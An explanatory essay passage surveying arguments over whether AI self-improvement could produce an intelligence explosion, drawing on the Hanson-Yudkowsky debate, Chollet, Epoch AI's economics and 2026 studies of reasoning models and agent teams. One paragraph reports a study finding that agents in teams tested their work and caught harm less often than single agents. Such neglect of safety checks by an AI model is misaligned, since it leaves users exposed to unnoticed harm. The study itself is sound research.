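Vinding's explanation is that even a giant like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, limits on hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. They would then have to advance the whole economy, which people and machines are already working on. Vinding treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the question of whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply before,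 but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

Steady growth in hardware could still change the world a great deal. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that an AI would not race past human ability in days or weeks. An AI that fills 10,000 computers might have 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of testing, and the AI has no spare computers to test ideas in parallel, one round of improvements takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubled every eighteen months, the same AI would fit on 100 computers after ten years and on a single computer after twenty. By then a whole civilisation of such AIs could exist. Hertling's forecast depends on the hardware trend continuing, and therefore on the factories and suppliers behind it.

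### Hanson's toolmaker

In November 2008, Robin Hanson asked whether one company could take over the world by improving its own tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange that followed. Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, has identified a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and spends millions on making its toolmakers more productive. Eventually its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, sometimes in tight cycles, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

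Hanson says the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closer to UberTool than anyone else he knows of. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. The tools later spread everywhere, yet they don't seem to have made the team that invented them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

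Engelbart is only one case, and a team can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to the returns to its work. But Hanson's explanation fits chipmaking, where progress has come from many firms each solving a small part of the problem. He also lists conditions that make it harder for one competitor to leave the rest behind. If firms need inputs from each other, the winner's gains go partly to its suppliers, and if information leaks, rivals copy the best methods. Both conditions hold for a company with an AI that designs excellent chips, because it would still have to send the designs to TSMC, whose factories and know-how also serve its rivals.

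### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky thinks that Intel and Engelbart saw steady growth because their progress still depended on people, who did not get any faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compares them to somebody who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The bond raises that person's income by half a percent, and it stays there. Compound growth requires repeatedly reinvesting the payments at a decent rate. In the comments, Yudkowsky writes that Engelbart had bought bonds that paid little interest, because his inventions sped up his engineering a little, but not enough to produce many more inventions.

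To test whether Intel's loop was any stronger, Yudkowsky imagines giving its engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guesses that chips would double in power every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen. He thinks computing power wasn't what limited the engineers. A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to simulate on old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers at modest cost. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty, though nobody in the exchange had figures from Intel.

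Now suppose the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky assumes that chips double in speed every eighteen months of the engineers' own working time. After the first doubling, the engineers think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. If *y* is the engineers' elapsed working time and *t* is calendar time, then in suitable units d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant, so *y* goes to infinity at the finite date *C*. Yudkowsky doesn't expect infinite computing power, and points out that any physical limit on chips would flatten the curve.

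His argument explains why progress in chips never became explosive even though the returns to research were so high. An *r* above 1 leads to acceleration only if the thing being improved also does the research. Intel's chips were tools for human researchers, whose number and speed didn't double every eighteen months.

However, Yudkowsky imagines that the engineers, the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories all run on the chips, and that robots' hands and sensors speed up too. He says this is unrealistic and only meant to illustrate strong feedback. Progress would be slower in a laboratory whose AI thinks quickly but waits for an ordinary factory. The last column below shows this case, assuming that six of the original eighteen months are factory time that never shrinks.

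| Doubling of chip speed | People do the work | Everything speeds up with the chips | Six months of factory time stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 18 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Third | 18 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Fifth | 18 months | 1.1 months | 6.8 months |
| Tenth | 18 months | 1 day | 6 months |
| All ten | 15 years | 3 years | 7 years |

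The six-month delay is made up, but any fixed delay sets a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, so growth ends up steady. With a six-month delay, chips would double in speed twice a year, still three times the old pace. To get the growth in the middle column, AI would have to speed up the factories as much as it speeds up the thinking, and on the narrow view, there is no particular reason to expect that.

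Hanson objected more generally in the comments that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't have to accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model leaves out things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most such loops would stall, and gave the example of a program that optimises itself once and then can't improve any further.

AI research also still involved people in mid-2026, who decided which part of the code AI should improve, as the computer scientist Zitong Yang told Der Spiegel (2026).

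### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett extend the argument from chips to the whole economy in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think that AI capable of automating all research would be worth more in ordinary jobs. They are responding to a view they find in the writings and interviews of AI company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, that AI will matter mainly because it speeds up research and development. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating all research would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

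Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked), which rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, privately funded research accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much again, because governments spend less on research but each dollar has wider benefits. Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the total. About half of productivity growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment). Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job, and the spread of existing knowledge between firms.

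They estimate that increasing all labour by 10% would raise output by about 6%, while the same increase in research would raise it by only a little over 1%. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. So the largest market for an AI that can do human work is the ordinary work people already do.

The 20% figure probably understates what research contributes. Firms buy new machines partly because research has made those machines worth buying, but this method counts the purchase under investment. In the standard growth model, where investment follows technology, the 0.4 points would lead to about 0.7 points of productivity growth in the long run, or a little over a third of the total. Erdil and Barnett also consider an even more generous assumption, that research causes all the growth that labour and capital don't account for. Research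 would then matter about as much as capital but still only half as much as labour, so their ranking still holds, though by a smaller margin.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are hard to automate on their own. They judged which of fourteen tasks performed by medical scientists, ranked by importance, needed only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Six did, and only one of those was among the five most important. The top-ranked task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of twelve research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complicated use of computers. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect automation to spread through a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research.

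Erdil and Barnett therefore predict a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over more and more kinds of work, mainly because companies keep building more computing infrastructure. As the economy grows, companies invest in still more equipment and learn from using it, and growth eventually speeds up to perhaps ten times today's rate or more. Erdil and Barnett expect everybody to see this coming, after years of automation disrupting one industry after another.

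### Economic value and AI capability

Defenders of the narrow view have replied that AI research differs from medical research in ways that make it more likely to be among the first jobs AI takes over. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, and none of it involves toxic materials. Researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would pay even if the first AI workers were expensive to run. Mistakes matter less than in surgery, because a laboratory can try many ideas and keep the best. Regulators rarely require that a human do the work. AI companies also know this job better than any other and own detailed records of how their staff do it. AI already writes most of the code inside the leading companies, which supports this reply, though a researcher's job involves much more than writing code.

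Another reply is that output is the wrong measure of importance. A government that automated research on chips, weapons and cyberattacks might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its economy grew less. A cure for cancer would also be worth far more to people than it would add to national income.

These replies do little to weaken Erdil and Barnett's claim that automating research alone would raise output by less than automating labour broadly. That claim could be true even if an intelligence explosion happened inside one company. The leading companies employ only thousands of people, so replacing their researchers would barely change national statistics at first, even if it made the next model far more capable. For the same reason, we cannot use the 20% figure for past productivity growth to judge whether AI research can sustain itself.

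Their claim about capability needs separate evidence. Erdil and Barnett doubt that more thinking can make up for too few experiments. They point out that, of the fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, both three- to fourfold a year. That suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how hard they are to replace. To estimate this, they use a figure from American manufacturing, where economists have put the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines at 0.7. If the value were the same for ideas and experiments in AI research, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research. The manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI, because a factory worker without a machine may be far more helpless than a researcher limited to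 smaller experiments.

Erdil and Barnett also note that programming tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding up science. That was a fair observation in early 2025, but coding agents have improved enormously since, and many organisations have had little time to adapt to them.

Their economic claim matters for capability once a laboratory runs short of chips. Money for more chips has to come from investors or customers, and customers pay for AI that is useful in their own work. Erdil and Barnett say that AI could also speed up chip production, but only if companies deployed it widely in the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply it. Critics answer that the article overlooks the chip-technology loop, since AI that designed better chips could keep progress going without first automating the rest of the economy. That would require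 existing factories to be able to make the better chips. If the designs needed new machines, the laboratory would again have to wait for ASML and its suppliers.

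## The argument that capability comes from accumulated knowledge and culture

A laboratory with all the chips it needed could still lack knowledge, and people who hold the cultural form of the broad view think this shortage matters most. Civilisation took thousands of years to accumulate its facts, skills and habits, and even a brilliantly designed program would start with almost none of them.

### Hanson's argument from content

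In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program designed to discover useful rules of thumb, including better rules for discovering rules. It seemed to work well for a while, then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge, not because of their design. He therefore started Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, which he hoped would eventually contain enough knowledge to read and learn for itself. In December 2008, Hanson defended Cyc on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and added that if design matters less than people think, an intelligence explosion driven by better designs is less plausible.

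Hanson calls the two things content and architecture. According to Issawiki's *Architecture*, he defines content as a system's small, modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. For example, a cook's recipes are content, and whatever lets the cook's brain learn recipes is architecture.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, posted on Overcoming Bias after the two held a live debate in 2011, Hanson described what it would take for one small team to set off an explosion. There would have to be many powerful, undiscovered insights into how to think in general. A team that found one could build an AI better at finding the next than all the other research teams combined. After a few rounds, this AI would be so good at learning that it could start with almost no knowledge and, within weeks, know more than the rest of the world combined.

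Hanson thinks that insights that improve intelligence in general are rare. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements, and that innovations with wider scope are rarer. "Intelligence" covers practically every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would have enormous scope. Veteran AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. And most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

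Overcoming Bias' *The Betterness Explosion*, also from 2011, makes the same point with a parody. Suppose somebody discovered a theory of "betterness" and used it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at developing the theory. After a few rounds, this person could take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" is only a word for many separate things we want. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is the same kind of word, so making something broadly smarter means improving a great many abilities, which generally can't be done quickly. His one exception is removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and the drugged person improves at almost everything.

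In Overcoming Bias' *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson had made a similar comparison with cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet no one fully understands that organisation or expects a genius to derive a perfect city from a theory. Hanson writes that cities work well mostly because people have got lots of details right, and that minds are the same.

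Yudkowsky thought that perhaps about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. One reason was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that something general lies behind them. Another was that the invention of science had sped up progress in many unrelated fields at once. Hanson answered that the test scores might be correlated because of some overall resource in brain chemistry, and that the rise of science had depended more on a large enough community than on a new idea. He thought people had probably tried similar things earlier, but on too small a scale.

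Hanson's answer about test scores weakens his parody. If more of a single resource improves every mental ability together, a mind can become broadly better without a grand theory. Something like this happened with language models. Developers trained larger networks on more text, and the models improved at translation, programming, answering exam questions and many other tasks at once. Hanson was wrong to think that broad improvement is nearly always slow, but he was closer to the truth about its source, since these gains required enormous amounts of compute and content.

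Hanson's main target was also a version of the narrow view that its defenders no longer need. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he still describes the typical scenario as a small team with tiny resources finding one big innovation. Davidson and Houlden's model includes no such innovation. Its returns to research, *r*, measure the combined effect of many small improvements, which a company with a million AI researchers could make very quickly. Hanson would presumably reply, as he did about Engelbart, that small improvements come from a large community. In the 2011 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he gave the example of programming languages, which improve faster when more people use them. Whether a million copies of one model could replace such a community depends on how groups work.

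### What became of their predictions

By 2023, some of the claims from the debate were testable. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a review from that year, assesses them and puts Hanson slightly ahead. "Foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden, local explosion. The table lists four of the disputes.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No, it had almost no real understanding | Language models overtook it without using its database |
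| Would AI projects be able to share improvements easily? | Yes, because designs would converge | No, because each system would be too different | Most developers adopted neural networks, so a better method often works for text, speech and images |
| How much would compute matter? | A great deal | Far less than algorithms | From 2012 to 2020, the compute in AI training runs doubled about every six months |
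| Could AI skip most human knowledge? | No | Yes, with the right architecture | It could in the game of Go, but language models learned from a huge amount of human writing |

The reviewer sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc and with Hanson on the next two questions, and leaves the last open. On compute, Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. In the comments, readers disputed several of the verdicts. One thought Hanson should not get credit on the question of shared improvements, since developers mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away.

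Hanson expected AI systems that could use Cyc's tidy database to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing. One commenter on his 2008 post would not take this for granted. Another asked, in apparent disbelief, whether the first expected an AI to ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, but language models did go straight to the open web. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content, but he overestimated how hard it would be to get. This matters for take-off speed because his doubts about an explosion depended on content accumulating slowly, and one company can now train a model on whatever people have already written down in a single run.

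Yudkowsky and Hanson can also both claim language models as evidence, because their terms don't fit these systems well. The program that trains a model is fairly short and simple, as Yudkowsky would expect of a good architecture. The model it produces is a vast collection of learned details, which resembles what Hanson calls content. Issawiki suggests distinguishing these levels. Even if a finished mind consists almost entirely of content, there might still be a simple trick for acquiring it, and anyone who improved the trick would improve everything the mind learned.

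### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, took the cultural argument further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

Chollet first argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concludes that every intelligence is specialised. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for living as an octopus and a human's for living as a human, so a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

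Yudkowsky objects that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds where past events don't help predict future ones. Our world has patterns, and some methods can learn many more of them than others. He illustrates this with coins that may be biased. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads on the next flip after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This is one half before any flips and five sixths after four heads in a row. The table compares this rule with a cruder predictor and a person.

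| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 73% | Right from the first flip | Never learns | Never learns |
| Laplace's rule | Says about 73% after 200 flips | Says about 7% after 200 flips | Settles on one third and misses the pattern |
| A person | Learns the rough frequency | Learns the rough frequency | Soon predicts every flip |

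The fixed predictor is slightly better in the one world it was built for, and much worse elsewhere. In this sense a person is more general than Laplace's rule, and something else could be more general than a person. Yudkowsky's example refutes the claim that generality is meaningless, but it doesn't settle how much experience a general learner would need in a new situation, and Chollet's argument can still hold on that point alone. Yudkowsky agrees that some experience is always necessary, but sees no reason to assume it must be a lot. If an AI could learn to control an octopus's body in three days, it would hardly matter that it lacked the skill at first.

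Chollet also claims that surroundings limit what a mind can do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. People with exceptionally high IQs today aren't proportionally more powerful either. If a better brain were enough, Chollet argues, they would be solving the world's great unsolved problems.

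Yudkowsky replies that Newton and Einstein didn't have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. All humans share nearly the same design, so we can't learn much from their differences about what lies outside the human range. No human could have invented the whole art of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

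His argument about upper limits is the stronger one. But Chollet's ancient genius illustrates a narrower point, that the same brain achieves very different things depending on what it has been able to learn. An AI with a superb design but nothing to learn from would be in the same position.

### Ability stored outside the brain

Chollet's central claim is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. The brain is one module in this larger system. He argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI and that it will take a civilisation. He expects that a superhuman AI working on its own, like a person, will be unable to build something greater than itself. Such AIs will instead contribute to civilisation, which will use them to build better ones.

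According to Yudkowsky, the argument assumes that once a whole civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. He cites chess and Go as counterexamples. He also recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. A large group of brains can think very inefficiently because its members can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing.

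Both games, though, have fixed rules and a clear winner, and players need nothing beyond the board to practise. AI research is less clearly defined. Chollet claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress would be perhaps fifty times as fast. Davidson and Houlden later estimated that a comparable change, 900 times as much thinking, would speed progress up by a factor of about 8. Even this smaller gain is far from the zero that Chollet's claim would imply.

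The essay's last argument is that civilisation already improves itself, at a roughly steady rate. Science produces the tools for more science, yet Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training, work in narrower fields and find it harder to coordinate. Chollet thinks self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, because bottlenecks and opposing forces always arise.

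This claim is false as a general rule, and Yudkowsky gives the growth of the world economy as a counterexample. He largely agrees that it describes science in the recent past, but he attributes this to human institutions and human brains. Every new scientist has to start from nothing because nobody can copy an education from one brain to another, whereas an AI could copy what it had learned.

World output doesn't measure scientific progress, so it can't show that Chollet is wrong about physics. But his own comparison is also weak, because progress in physics has no natural unit. Whether the curve is straight or exponential depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. The rest of his argument is about diminishing returns, which *r* already takes into account. The record he describes also comes from science done by people, whose brains did not improve as their knowledge grew.

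### Civilisation as the self-improving system

Chollet treats the recursive loop of civilisation as a reason to expect steady progress. Vinding explains this loop more fully in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Language let people develop concepts together, which helped them improve their technology. Better technology, such as books, telescopes and particle accelerators, then helped them refine their concepts. Vinding regards this as the real story of recursive self-improvement. The improvement happened through exchange between people and in the things they made, over thousands of years in which the brain itself changed little.

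On this account, people who expect an improved AI "brain" to leap ahead on its own have misread how humans became powerful. Vinding also thinks the largest leaps can't happen again because humanity has already made them. It went from having no science to predicting the motion of the planets, and from having no lasting technology to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A smarter successor could add to these achievements, but it could not repeat the step from having no science or technology to having them.

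An educated person in 1700 could have made a similar argument that no step from zero to one remained. Newton had already explained the motion of the planets, and people had had writing, farming and metalworking for thousands of years. By Vinding's standard, nearly everything since then has been a matter of degree, including engines, vaccines and computers. Ruling out another step from zero to one therefore doesn't rule out changes as large as these.

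Vinding also argues that human ability spans a wide range, whereas some people picture the village idiot and Einstein as close neighbours on a scale that stretches far beyond both. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of around 3600 for perfect play. On those figures, the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than forty years, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

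Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game, and there may be much more room to surpass human ability in engineering or medicine. Still, the beginner and the champion have brains of the same basic design. Much of the difference in their skill comes from practice and from what earlier players worked out, as the cultural view would predict.

Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation is a feedback loop, but he thinks we can conclude little from that label. A nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and a much faster one. Civilisation's loop has run at the speed of human conversation, education and careers, so we can't infer from its history how fast a similar loop would run if the participants learned in days and passed on what they knew by copying files.

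### Would a self-improving AI do better to trade?

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a program can go on improving itself without limit. At the time, learning programs such as Eurisko had repeatedly started well and then stalled, and many researchers had come to regard unlimited self-improvement as a fallacy. Hall suspects that the average human mind also falls just short of universality. Learning quickly requires assumptions about what to look for, and a person with the wrong assumptions can stay stuck for life.

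A scientific community can escape this trap, because its members start from different assumptions and newcomers overturn what their elders believed. Hall sees no limit to what science as a whole can learn. He concludes that runaway improvement would require a community of AIs as good as research scientists, not just a single AI as able as an ordinary person, and that take-off would therefore be slower than some had feared.

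Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. The opposite happened, as AI's share of the code at leading companies shows. His condition about a community has also become easier to meet. Hall points out that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. With enough compute, one company could run such a community.

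Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI equal to one person would gain more from trade than from working on itself. (The institute is a non-profit that promotes new technologies.) The calculation assumes an improvement rate that takes the combined work of 30,000 people, which gives each person a "productivity coefficient" of 0.00002. Working alone, the AI would therefore improve itself at a rate of practically zero. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year, since the rest of the world is improving hardware anyway. It should stop trading only when it could match that outside progress by itself.

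This is a good argument about one AI, but by its own numbers it stops working once the AI can do the work of about 30,000 such people. The 30,000 coefficients add up to 0.6, roughly the yearly growth in computing power if it doubles every eighteen months, so at that point the AI would no longer fall behind by working on itself. A company running hundreds of thousands of copies of its model would be well past that point if each copy could do a researcher's job.

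Companies also don't have to choose between selling access to their models and using them for research. They do both, and buy chips with the proceeds from sales. Foresight Institute's *The software of civilization* argues that most AIs will serve their purpose better if they are connected to everything else. An automated chauffeur, for instance, drives better if it knows what nearby cars are about to do. This is a reason to expect AI to remain involved with the wider world, but it doesn't show that an AI working on AI research would have to.

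### Does a well-read AI need a society?

All these arguments start from the fact that people are capable mainly because of their culture. It doesn't follow from this alone that an AI that has already learned from humanity's written knowledge also needs a society.

Chollet supports that step with reports of children who grew up in the wild and could never acquire language afterwards. Yudkowsky replies that human children have nearly always grown up among adults, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop without them. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but the light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. People's needs reflect the conditions in which they evolved, and a designer might be able to build a mind without those needs.

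Among other things, a society stores knowledge and teaches it to each new generation. People depend on both because they forget, learn slowly and die. An AI developer can store the same knowledge on disks, train one model on it, and copy that model as often as it likes. So the fact that people need a society for these two jobs doesn't show that AI needs one for them too.

Society also discovers things, and here the inference is stronger. The written record leaves out a great deal. The 2023 review lists how to swing an axe, run a large research team and calm a crying baby, along with knowledge that no single person holds because it exists only in economic and social relationships. An AI that lacks such knowledge must learn it from people or from its own practice. Reading also won't be enough to learn something that nobody has discovered yet.

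AlphaGo Zero could replace centuries of human experience because it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won each game. Hanson considered its success very weak evidence against his view, which had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, started from records of human games. Yudkowsky said Hanson's position might still hold if the real world contains many facts that people have collected over centuries and that even a fast thinker would find very hard to learn. He doubted that it does, but he didn't promise proof and asked people to watch for evidence.

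Hanson and Chollet both still seem to hold this view. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson says that history gives us reason to start with a very low probability for a sudden explosion. He adds that firms are already superintelligences and improve only slowly. This comparison has the same problem as the one with Intel, because a firm's tools improve while the people who use them stay the same.

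Researchers still counted Chollet among the critics in 2026. His views on AI's ability to adapt also draw on a more recent test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he designed to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he called it the most basic test of that ability and said that a system that passes has at least some of it. In October of that year, in a remark about learning in general, Chollet said that understanding "doesn't come from passive content consumption" and that learners have to build it for themselves. If that holds for AI, reading what people have written is only a beginning. But a learner can do the active practice he describes alone, if it has some way to find out when it is wrong.

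The cultural argument is therefore weakest when applied to AI research, which is where the narrow view needs it to be weak. The field is unusually well documented, and a laboratory can test a new training method on its own chips, without help from the rest of society. The argument is much stronger against the idea that the resulting AI would be good at everything. To learn how a hospital or a shipyard really works, the AI would have to deal with the people who run one.

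## The argument that intelligence grows through social organisation

To solve hard problems, a group needs shared knowledge and ways to divide the work, settle disagreements and catch mistakes. On the social form of the broad view, improvements in these ways of working together produced the great jumps in intelligence of the past and will produce the next one. Evans and colleagues made this case in *Science* in 2026. They think the picture of one mind improving itself until it surpasses everyone is almost certainly wrong.

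### Larger units of thought

Evans and colleagues argue that several earlier "intelligence explosions" each came from a new social unit, not from better individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, not as their habitats became more difficult. Language let people pass on knowledge and add to it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could coordinate people for longer than any member's career. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

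The primate example doesn't fit this argument well. It relies on the "social brain hypothesis", that higher intelligence evolved mainly to cope with the demands of social life, which implies that individual brains improved too. Since the invention of writing, organisation has been one of the few things people could improve quickly, whereas an AI developer can also improve the individual model. The past is good evidence that organisation can greatly increase ability, but it gives little evidence about whether organisation or individual models would improve faster in AI.

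Evans and colleagues imagine that in the next intelligence explosion, an agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. People would join agents in changing combinations that Evans and colleagues call "centaurs". For example, one person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people.

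Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Companies now make AI behave well largely by training it on human judgements of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents fill well-defined roles. A court, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Governments would also need their own AI systems to check those used by companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias.

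An experiment with software agents supports the emphasis on roles. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than teams. Agents in teams were less likely to test their work, discover harm and try to fix it, and these three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap. When the researchers made one agent responsible for safety, the team behaved much more like a single agent.

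### Conversation inside one model

Evans and colleagues believe that AI models have already begun to reason socially, even when they work alone. They rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer. The other four did not have this training. Another AI model then searched the written reasoning for four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them.

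DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base but without reasoning training. It was also 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. These figures account for the length of the text and the problem the model was working on. QwQ-32B differed even more from the model most closely related to it.

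To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or realises something. About two thirds of this feature's activity occurs in conversational text. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

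They also trained a model with three billion parameters on the game, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, without being rewarded for it. Models that had first studied example dialogues learned faster than models that had studied solutions in a single voice. After 40 training steps, the models trained on dialogues got 38% of the problems right, and the others 28%. In another family of models, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

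This is good evidence that small models reason better when they question and revise their own work, but weaker evidence that the process is social. People working alone also mutter "oh" or "wait" when they notice a mistake in their arithmetic. Strengthening the feature led the model to check its results nearly six more times per problem, although the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar strategies, based on their statistical analysis. Randomly chosen conversational features helped far less, improving accuracy by only about four points more than random features unrelated to conversation. Something about this marker of surprise seems to matter more than conversation in general.

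Evans and colleagues also claim more than the experiment can support when they write that conversation "causally accounts" for the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks. The interventions were on small models, mainly in an arithmetic game, and the evidence for the large models is correlational.

The voices inside a model also lack the varied information that helps make human groups useful, because they share the same training and the same text. A Sumerian accounting system worked because many officials recorded grain that the others had never seen. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether the models' reasoning is a discussion or one mind simulating a discussion. The answer hardly matters to the dispute about an intelligence explosion, because if a society can fit inside one model, a laboratory can train it without outside help.

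### Teams against single agents

Separate agents that divide up a task are closer to the social units Evans and colleagues have in mind. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In some teams the agents worked independently, while in others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

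| Task | Average score of teams, compared with a single agent |
| --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Searching the web | From 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | From 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line work | 19% lower with a coordinator, 2% higher with independent agents |
| Fixing software | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

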